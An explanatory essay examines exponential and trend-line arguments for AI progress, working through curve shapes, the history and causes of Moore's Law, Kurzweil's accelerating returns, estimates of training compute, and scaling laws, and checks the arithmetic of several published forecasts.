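# Exponential-growth and trend-line arguments for AI progress, from Moore's Law to the Kardashev scale

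## What a trend-line argument claims and the arithmetic behind it

In a trend-line argument, a forecaster claims that a measured quantity will reach some level by some date because its past growth will continue. The most familiar example in technology is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters of AI progress now extrapolate the computing power used to train models, the length of the tasks that models complete, and company revenue and share prices. They usually want to predict when AI will be able to do most human work, or when it will change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did.

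Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the best-known arguments of this kind in June 2024 in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, he estimates that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grew 3,000 to 10,000 times between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). The longer-run pace was about half an order of magnitude a year. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is a factor of about 3.2.) He adds another half a year for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Multiplying the two factors, he expects about 100,000 times GPT-4's "effective compute" by the end of 2027. He compares GPT-2's abilities roughly to a preschooler's and GPT-4's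 to a smart high-school student's. He argues that another jump of that size could bring models that do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and that finding this plausible "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

A trend-line argument has four parts: a measured series, a curve fitted to it, a projection of the curve to some date, and an inference from the projected number to a claim about the world. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other three are right.

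The data series may be unreliable, because leading companies have stopped publishing their efficiency gains and the recent figures for language models are outside estimates. The curve may be wrong, since about half of the growth in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, counted in orders of magnitude, came in a single year, when OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling a data center. The projection may also run into a limit, such as the supply of text on the internet, which Aschenbrenner himself names. His arithmetic is loose too. Growth of one order of magnitude a year for four years gives a factor of 10,000, not 100,000. Reaching 100,000 requires either counting nearly five years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2027, or assuming a training cluster that costs over $100 billion. The final step rests on exam scores and an analogy with schoolchildren. Compute could grow as projected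 and the models could still make poor researchers, or they could become good ones with much less compute.

### Three curves

Most disputes about which curve to fit concern three shapes, which differ in what happens to the percentage growth rate (growth per year divided by present size).

| Curve | Differential equation | Formula | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dy/dt = ky | y = y₀e^(kt) | k, constant |
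| S-curve (logistic) | dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L) | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | k(1 − y/L), falls toward zero |
| Hyperbolic | dy/dt = y²/C | y = C / (s − t) | y/C, rises as y rises |

Here y is the quantity, t is time, and y₀ is the value at time zero. The constant k sets the pace of exponential growth and the early pace of the S-curve. L is the S-curve's ceiling, and m is its midpoint, when y equals half of L and is growing fastest in absolute terms. The constant C sets the pace of the hyperbola, and s is the date at which the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity, whereas an exponential has a finite value at every date.

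World population followed something close to hyperbolic growth for about three centuries. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the population record and found that it reached infinity in November 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer data and got 2030. Since about 2000, population has fallen well below the curve. Yakovenko's hyperbola implies over 37 billion people in 2023, when there were about 8 billion. Forecasters consider hyperbolic growth for AI because AI systems that do AI research could create a feedback loop in which the percentage growth rate itself rises.

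The S-curve causes more trouble in practice because its early part looks like an exponential. We can compare an invented quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with two S-curves that have the same starting value and the same k, but ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
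| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6,210 |

By year 6, an analyst has seen almost the same numbers in all three cases, and a 10% measurement error would hide the difference. Eight years later, the exponential is 17 times as high as the lower S-curve. Throughout the table, an S-curve falls below the exponential by a percentage about equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. The shortfall is 6% at 6% of the ceiling and 20% at 20%, and it reaches half only at the midpoint.

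*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why early data from an S-curve carry plenty of information about the growth rate k but very little about the ceiling L or the midpoint. While y is small compared with L, the term (1 − y/L) is close to 1, so the equation for the S-curve is nearly the equation for the exponential. The paper also constructs a family of S-curves in which growth is *exactly* exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only afterwards. No number of measurements taken before that point, even perfect ones, would reveal where such a curve levels off.

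### Logarithmic charts and doubling times

Forecasters usually draw these series on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal factors: the gridlines run 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives log y = log y₀ + (k log e)t, which is the equation of a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. An S-curve starts out straight on such a chart and then flattens. A hyperbola bends upward. (To test for a hyperbola, Yakovenko plots 1/y instead, which falls in a straight line to zero at the date s.)

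A logarithmic chart makes large misses look small. In year 8 of the example, the lower S-curve is already 20% below the exponential, but the two points are only a tenth of a gridline apart, so a reader would take them for the same trend.

People state the slope of the line in several ways, which makes forecasts hard to compare. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. Conversely, if it grows by a factor of g a year, it doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months.

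| Doubling time | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 0.15 | 8 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 0.52 | about 1,250 |
| 4 months | 8 | 0.90 | about 262,000 |

Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year is a doubling about every seven months. The last column shows why the exact doubling time matters. After six years, doubling every four months gives a total about 200 times as large as doubling every seven months. Percentages are also easy to get wrong, since a quantity that ends the year at 3.3 times its starting size has grown by 230%, not 330%.

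### Inputs, performance and effects

A data series about AI can measure what developers put in (money, chips, training compute), how well the models perform on some test, or what happens in the economy once people use them (revenue, output per worker, jobs). Growth in one does not convert into growth in another at any fixed rate, and much confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) treats growth in the length of tasks AI can complete as growth in capability. It uses measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI models, of the length of task a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every seven months, and the paper concludes that AI systems become over three times "more capable" each year and will be over 1,000 times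 as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to task length, and someone who can carry out a year-long project is not obviously 2,000 times as capable as someone who can only manage a one-hour task. The paper concedes that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), offers a more careful scheme. It separates the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products, and both from its measurable effects on productivity, labor markets or security. The report treats inputs as a cruder, supplementary measure, since a given amount of compute does not determine what a model can do. The gaps between these stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity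 gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may not apply. Still, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often use a measurable threshold instead, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The world economy grows at around 3% a year, so this would mean growth of about 30%, with the economy doubling in under three years rather than more than twenty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined by performance. Sarma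 and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore goes from a series of inputs to a claim about performance, and it would need a further step to reach transformative AI.

### Why trust a trend, and why not

The first argument for trend lines is that people are bad at estimating compound growth. They tend to expect change in a straight line and are then surprised, a failing the physicist Albert Bartlett called "our inability to understand the exponential function". Professional forecasters can make the same mistake. In August 2021, a group of them predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions on which the best models had scored about 5%. The actual score was around 50%, far above the top of their range, according to Situational Awareness.

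Predictions that a trend is about to stop have often done badly too. Scott Alexander collects several in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). UN demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly made the same mistake with solar power. Alexander's favorite case is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), by a team at Wharton. The team fitted several curves to METR's data, found that an S-curve fitted best, and projected a plateau in the near future. The next model released did not fit the curve. Sandberg and colleagues had warned five years earlier that S-curves chosen for their fit to past data tend to put the bend close to the present. One of their examples is a July 2020 paper that forecast 14 million COVID-19 infections in total. Within about a year, the count was at least ten times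 that.

Alexander's list covers only one kind of failure, however, and doesn't count the trends that did stop. He mentions one of these, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last generation of engines reached its limit. Von Foerster's hyperbola is another. The list is therefore good evidence that people cannot tell when a trend will bend by looking at the curve, but much weaker evidence that any particular trend will continue.

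The main objection to trend lines is that a chart doesn't show what causes the trend. In *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026, one participant quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that someone who says a trend will continue, without a solid account of what causes it, might as well say that "a wizard did it". The participant applies this objection to the AI company Anthropic, whose annualized revenue rose 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Another six years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world's present output. The same reasoning, applied to the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's, has it overtaking the United States economy in 30 years. The participant's arithmetic here is off by a factor of about a hundred, since at its growth rate the chain would reach only some $375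 billion by then and would need about sixty years to overtake the economy. But people would reject the projection even with the correct figures, because they know roughly what makes a sandwich chain grow and what would stop it.

A defender of the revenue argument replied in the same debate that nobody needs to project revenue growth forever. If AI revenue reached $1–3 trillion a year and was still growing strongly, the defender argued, that would itself be fairly strong evidence of AGI or transformative AI. This is a fair reply, but it changes the argument, because the evidence would then be the level of revenue rather than the slope of the trend.

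Both sides accept that exponential growth eventually ends. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) emphasizes that every real exponential flattens, and Alexander agrees, but without a date this tells a forecaster very little. The two sides disagree about who owes an explanation. Deutsch demands one from anyone who expects the trend to continue. Alexander thinks the burden is on those who expect it to stop early, and proposes that someone who knows nothing about the process should assume the trend will last about as long again as it already has. But he also says that the best way to predict a trend is to understand what generates it, which the critics could hardly dispute. For Aschenbrenner's compute series, at least part of the cause is known. Most of the growth came from rising investment, helped by chips specialized for AI, and forecasters can find out how much further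 spending can rise.

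## Choosing a quantity and asking why it grows: the case of Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the precedent behind most trend-line arguments about AI. It lasted for decades, engineers understand its causes fairly well, and several people published forecasts of it, so we can check how much knowing the causes helped forecasters. People also redefined the law more than once, and much of its reputation for accuracy depends on those changes.

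### What Moore wrote

Gordon Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when a trade magazine asked him to look ten years ahead. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mainly about cost. Putting more components, such as transistors and resistors, on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each becomes cheaper. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and beyond some size these losses push the cost per component back up. So at any date, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. In 1965 it was about 50. Moore estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

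According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. Mollick (2006), who interviewed Moore for a history of the law, adds that the last point was a product Fairchild had not yet released. But Moore also checked whether the projected chip was physically possible. With the tolerances that manufacturers had already reached, a quarter of a million components would fit on a square inch, so the projected 65,000 needed only a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making such chips without defects and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed". He made no projection beyond ten years.

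By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and the annual doubling had roughly held. Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32 times. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness, because designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components. Of the sixteen doublings, area accounted for 4.3, finer lines for 5 and cleverness for 6.6.

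Cleverness was nearly exhausted, though, because components already covered almost the whole surface of a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device. Moore thought better packing could add another factor of four at most. The other two causes would give a doubling about every 21 months if they continued at their old pace. He forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore got the slope right, partly by luck. Mollick reports that charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown therefore came almost immediately, and the chips of the late 1970s had fewer components than Moore had projected.

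Moore also chose which chips to plot. His 1975 chart has none from 1965 to 1968 because, as he explained four years later, he could find hardly any products from those years that came close to what was possible. That is reasonable in a chart of the production frontier. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the chart for a wider audience without the qualification, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Mollick thinks the missing chips would have made the line look much less regular.

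The doubling time also kept changing. Mollick found that density doubled about every 26 months across 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Nobody he asked could trace the popular figure of 18 months, although the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis credits it to an Intel executive, David House, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Over ten years, doubling every 12 months gives a factor of about 1,000, every 18 months about 100, and every 24 months 32. Someone who claims that Moore's Law has held since 1965 is therefore combining forecasts that differ thirtyfold within a decade.

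### Why the transistor count kept growing

The cause that lasted longest was the shrinking of components. Chip makers print circuits onto silicon with light, and if they halve the width of the lines and the spaces between them, four times as many components fit in the same area. In the late 1970s the industry expected printing with light to fail by the mid-1980s, and some firms spent heavily on replacements, but ordinary improvements kept it going.

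For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and ran no hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule, known as Dennard scaling, in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and cut the voltage by the same proportion. The transistor then takes up half the area and can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to about a third (0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34). Even at the higher speed, each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many fit in the same space, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

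This stopped working in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to switch off properly, and lowering that threshold by a tenth of a volt or less increases the leakage current about tenfold. Once the voltage stopped falling, shrinking transistors again with the usual gain in speed would have doubled the heat per unit of area. Engineers kept shrinking transistors but largely stopped raising clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Instead, they put several processors on each chip.

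Manufacturers also got better with practice. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. The general form, Wright's law, is

C = C₁x^(−b),

where x is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first and C the cost of the latest. A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to b = 0.32. If production grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), the formula becomes C = C₁e^(−bgt), and cost falls exponentially with time too. A chart of cost against date therefore cannot show whether the calendar or the amount produced is the better guide. The two come apart when production speeds up or slows down, because under Wright's law a slump in orders also slows the fall in cost. Experience isn't the only possible explanation for such a pattern, either. Mollick attributes the falling cost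 of memory chips to economies of scale, meaning that large production runs are more efficient, whatever the maker has learned.

Competition then held companies to the pace. Memory chips from different makers are interchangeable, so whoever reached the market first could build up volume and cut prices before the others arrived. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research program, with the government paying about 40% of the cost. For the next generation of memory, American firms tried ambitious new techniques and ran late. The Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs, beat most of the American firms by almost two years, and by 1983 had three-quarters of the world market. After that, Mollick argues, a company could not risk falling behind the expected date or delaying a product to leap ahead.

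From 1992 the American industry also published roadmaps, which became international in 1998 and ran until 2016. They listed the line widths that chip makers wanted in each future year and the problems to solve first. Companies that make lenses or chemicals for chip factories have to start work years before their customers need the product, and the roadmaps turned the forecast into a target by giving all these companies the same date to aim for.

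Probably little of the trend's first decade was self-fulfilling. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody had been planning their business around his 1975 forecast, and companies identified the industry's pace with Moore's Law only by the mid-1980s. Targets also could not override physics. The 2001 roadmap projected that clock speeds would pass 10 gigahertz by 2010, but they never came close.

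### The cost of keeping the line straight

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much research went into Moore's Law. They divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while the transistor count kept doubling about every two years. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so it fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. At 2014's productivity, the number of researchers employed in 1971 would have needed about 36 years to double the transistor count once.

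The factor of 18 depends on what one counts. It drops to 8 if each firm's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 under a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since the company was tiny in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research. Because researchers may duplicate each other's work, Bloom and colleagues also consider halving the growth rate of effort, which they call an extreme adjustment. Even then, effort would have risen more than fourfold.

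A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds the word "harder" odd. By that commentator's count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so one more doubling added as much density as all the earlier ones combined, and it should be no surprise that this took 25 times as many people. This is a fair complaint about the baseline, and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it when they say that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential *growth* is getting harder to achieve. But either way, the line stayed straight because the industry increased its research effort by almost 7% a year, so a forecaster who extends the line is also assuming that the effort will keep rising.

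The growth in semiconductor research was affordable because research began as a very small part of the economy and took 43 years to grow 18-fold. Training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or 18-fold in about two and a half years, and most of that growth has come from higher spending. An AI trend that depends on spending growing this fast will run short of money much sooner than Moore's Law did, unless the price of computing falls faster or AI systems take over enough of the research.

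### Four series that came apart

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered Moore's Law dead, while Intel's chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, took the opposite view, according to doc.surf's *Moore's law*. Both could cite supporting data. In the 1990s, transistor count, clock speed, cost per transistor and price-performance (computing speed per dollar) all improved together, and people used "Moore's Law" for any of them. By 2025, people could no longer use the term interchangeably for all four.

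| Series | Earlier figure | Figure for 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 114 billion (Apple M1 Ultra, 2022) | 184 billion (Apple M3 Ultra) | 1.6 times in three years, a doubling time of over four years |
| Peak clock speed | 3.8 gigahertz (Intel Pentium 4, 2004) | 5.7 gigahertz (AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D) | 1.5 times in 20 years |
| Cost per transistor | TSMC's 3-nanometer process | TSMC's 2-nanometer process | between 4% lower and 30% higher |
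| Price-performance, 32-bit arithmetic at launch price | 52 trillion operations a second per $1,000 (Nvidia RTX 4090, 2022) | 52 trillion (Nvidia RTX 5090) | almost none |

Even the transistor count depends on how one defines a chip. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and from then to Apple's M3 Ultra the count doubled almost exactly every two years on average. But the M3 Ultra is two pieces of silicon joined together. Nvidia's leading AI processor went from 80 billion transistors in 2022 to 208 billion in 2024, faster than Moore's Law, because Nvidia also moved from one piece of silicon to two. Each piece had only 30% more transistors than the 2022 processor.

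Clock speed shows the clearest break. It doubled about every 2.7 years from 1971 to 2004, and if that rate had continued, it would now be around 700 gigahertz.

The row on cost is the least certain. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, says its 2-nanometer process fits about 15% more circuitry onto a given area than the process before it. It doesn't publish prices, but press estimates in 2025 put the new wafers at 10% to 50% more than the old ones. Even at the low end, cost per transistor is no longer halving every two years. The definition in Intel's *Press Kit*, a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", therefore combines transistor count, which is still growing, with cost per transistor, which has roughly stalled. Moore's original forecast was about the number of components at the lowest cost, so by his measure the stall matters more than the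 growth.

The price-performance comparison covers only two graphics cards and 27 months, and its result depends on the measure used. On Nvidia's figures for the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, performance per dollar doubled over the same period. Part of that gain came from Nvidia counting operations on 4-bit numbers where it had previously counted 8-bit ones. That part of the gain may be a real improvement for someone running a language model, but it doesn't help a user who needs 32-bit precision.

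### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking but thought it wouldn't matter. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that Moore's Law would end by 2019. He plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept rising through every change of technology, and it rose faster over time. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

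Kurzweil's explanation has three parts. People use each generation of tools to build the next. As a technology becomes more useful, they put more money into it, which raises the growth rate. And when one technique reaches its limits, a new one replaces it. He generalized this to all technology, and to biological evolution before it. Since he thought the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, he expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

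The semiconductor data fit the second step poorly. Spending did rise sharply, as Bloom and colleagues show, but an 18-fold increase in research only kept the growth rate of transistor density constant. The third step rests on four past transitions from one technology to the next, which were picked out with hindsight and can't be used to predict when a fifth will come.

The acceleration did not continue either. Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy around 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* compares this projection with data he later collected, which fell short by two orders of magnitude. Computing kept getting cheaper, but much more slowly than he had projected. The Long Now Foundation (2005), in its summary of a talk that year, lists clock speed, which had already stalled, among the charts Kurzweil showed as evidence of "no slowing in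 overall progress".

Kurzweil's evidence for progress in general is weaker than his evidence for computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he charts milestones from the Big Bang to the internet, with steadily shrinking gaps between them. The data came from Modis, who became one of his sharpest critics. Kurzweil presented the data as 15 independent lists, but Modis (2006) points out in *The Singularity Myth* that one list consisted of his own guesses, that he had supplied the dates for another, and that the fifteenth was an average of 13 of the others. Another list came from a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

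A deeper problem is that even independent lists of milestones would almost always get denser toward the present, because people know the recent past in more detail and find it more important. Modis's combined list has 28 entries covering 15.5 billion years, and 15 of them fall in the last 600,000 years. The list also includes the first orangutan, presumably because orangutans are fairly close relatives of ours.

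Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, offers some defense by comparing Kurzweil's list with one that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled without knowing of it. The two lists fit almost the same hyperbola, which reaches infinity around 2027 for Panov's and around 2029 for Kurzweil's. It is therefore unlikely that Kurzweil or Modis bent the data to get the result, though Panov would share the bias toward the recent past. Unlike Kurzweil, Korotayev takes the date as the point after which change starts to slow down.

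Kurzweil replied to Modis in the same book as Modis's 2012 chapter. He wrote that he had always said each single technology follows an S-curve. He argued that his law covers only basic measures of information technology, above all calculations per second per dollar, so Modis's examples of growth that leveled off, such as car accidents, AIDS cases and GDP, are irrelevant. In his view, even the number of transistors on a chip measures just one technology. He accepted that physics sets a limit, but put it trillions of times above the level at the time.

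This is a good reply on computing. Kurzweil had named speed per dollar as the best measure in 2001, so he didn't switch to it after another series had failed. But the reply gives up much of the scope of his 2001 essay, which was about technology in general and the pace of evolution. A law restricted to the price of calculation doesn't predict how fast medicine or manufacturing will improve. He also didn't answer the criticism of the milestone lists.

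Modis's own forecasts have done no better. In 2012 he fitted an S-curve to transistor counts and expected them to grow less than eightfold before leveling off in the late 2020s. The largest processors then had about 3 billion transistors, so his forecast implied a ceiling below 25 billion, but each half of the M3 Ultra has 92 billion. Later, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he argued that the exponential version of the milestone trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. Someone who ranks deep learning alongside the internet would disagree, and no measurement could settle the disagreement.

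### Checking an AI trend against Moore's Law

When someone describes an AI trend as "like Moore's Law", these checks will usually show how far the comparison holds.

- Ask for the exact quantity, and who chose the data points. METR's task lengths depend on the kind of task and on the success rate required; asking for 80% success instead of 50% shortens every one of them. If the chart shows only record-setting models, it describes the frontier, as Moore's did, and the typical product may be well behind.

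- Find out whether the definition came before the data. A trend deserves more trust if someone published the quantity and the slope first and later models then landed on the line. If the doubling time has been revised along the way, each version needs its own score.

- Split the growth into its causes and ask how far each can go. Moore foresaw the slowdown of the 1970s because he noticed that one cause out of three was nearly used up, which he could not have seen in the total. For training compute, the causes are spending, the price-performance of chips and the length of the training run.

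- Look at how fast the effort is growing. If spending or staff must double every year to keep the line straight, work out what they would have to be at the end of the projection.

- Check the series closest to the conclusion. A claim that AI will replace office workers depends on what a completed and checked piece of work costs, and that could stall while models keep getting larger, or fall quickly while they stay the same size.

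- Ask whether anyone is aiming at the number. Roadmaps made Moore's Law steadier, and a chip with twice as many transistors really does have them. A test score is easier to inflate, because a developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the test without making it equally better at anything else.

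## Measuring the computing power behind AI

Training compute has grown much faster than transistor counts have, mainly because companies bought more chips. Forecasters extrapolate it more than any other input to AI, since models trained with more compute have usually performed better. But most of the figures are estimates by outsiders. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published data suggesting that compute predicts a model's abilities less well than many forecasts assume.

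### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a company discloses the size of its model and of its training data, the estimate takes one line. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. So

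C ≈ 6ND,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that peak they reach, and the length of the run in seconds. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B (2024) to use both methods. Its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta also reported 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s, which peak at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at roughly 40% of that. This second method gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 15% more.

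OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish how much compute they use to train their leading models. Analysts have to infer it from the size of a company's data centers, its prices or how fast its models write, and their estimates can be several times too high or too low. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish provided a rare check on these estimates. He wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Anthropic had earlier contacted a writer, quoted in Willison (2025), to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

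### Where the growth came from

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Training compute is the money invested in chips, multiplied by the computing speed per dollar and the length of the run, so its growth can be split among these three factors. Epoch AI has estimated that speed per dollar improves by around 30% a year and that training runs lengthen by around 20% a year. If total growth is 4.5 times a year, the middle of the range, increased spending has to account for the rest.

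| Component | Factor per year | Share of the growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Money tied up in chips | 2.9 | 70% |
| Speed per dollar | 1.3 | 17% |
| Length of the training run | 1.2 | 12% |
| Training compute | 4.5 | 100% |

The spending row is what remains after the other rows are accounted for, so it also includes any gains from keeping chips in use more of the time or from doing arithmetic with fewer digits, and it is probably somewhat too high. The table implies that the cost of a run grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year, since longer runs use the chips for longer. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated costs directly and found that they had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a range of roughly two to three.

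Most of the growth in training compute came from companies spending more. Longer training runs cannot add to that growth for much longer, because a run that lasts more than about a year will be overtaken by one that starts later on better chips. If spending also stopped rising, better chips would be the only remaining source of growth, at 30% a year.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend, eight years later

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which popularized the idea that training compute follows its own growth law. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but they didn't forecast that it would last another eight years.

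Eight years contain 28 such doublings, which multiply to about 300 million. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, topped the 2018 chart with roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, so the trend would have reached about 6 × 10³¹ by 2026. xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), one of the largest runs with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's figures. That is about 2,500 times as many as AlphaGo Zero, but the trend is still too high by a factor of about 100,000. If someone has secretly trained a model with ten times as much compute as Grok 4, the trend is too high by a factor of about 10,000.

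The trend was too expensive to last eight years. In 2018 the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars. If chips' speed per dollar improves by 30% a year, it rises about eightfold in eight years, so spending would have had to rise almost 40-million-fold to sustain the trend. A $5 million cluster would have grown into one worth nearly $200 trillion, while the whole world produces about $110 trillion a year. Even if runs also became four times as long, the cluster would have cost about $45 trillion.

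The field could keep up the pace until 2018 because it started with almost no computing power. The first system on the chart, the image classifier AlexNet, trained for under a week on two consumer graphics cards. A large company could afford to go from two cards to a few thousand chips. Growth fell behind the trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used about twice as much compute, whereas the trend implied about 550 times as much.

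AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual system to end a chart on. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, so it spent most of its compute generating its own training data. On a line drawn from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, training compute doubles about every eight months, which is slower than Epoch AI's estimate because the line starts from such a high point.

### Why exponential inputs can give modest results

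One way to measure how much models improve as compute grows is by their loss in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and its loss measures how badly it does. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI calls the same number log-perplexity.

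Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) that loss falls as a power of compute:

L = (C₀/C)^α, with α about 0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. Compute that grows 4.5 times a year therefore buys a fall in loss of about 7% a year, and compute that grows only 30% a year buys a little over 1%. Later versions of the formula add a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because nobody could predict every next word in a text.

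On this view, AI progress has been fairly steady only because companies kept multiplying the resources behind it. If a score rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute, spending has to grow exponentially for the score to follow a straight line over time on ordinary axes. If spending levels off, progress slows but doesn't necessarily stop.

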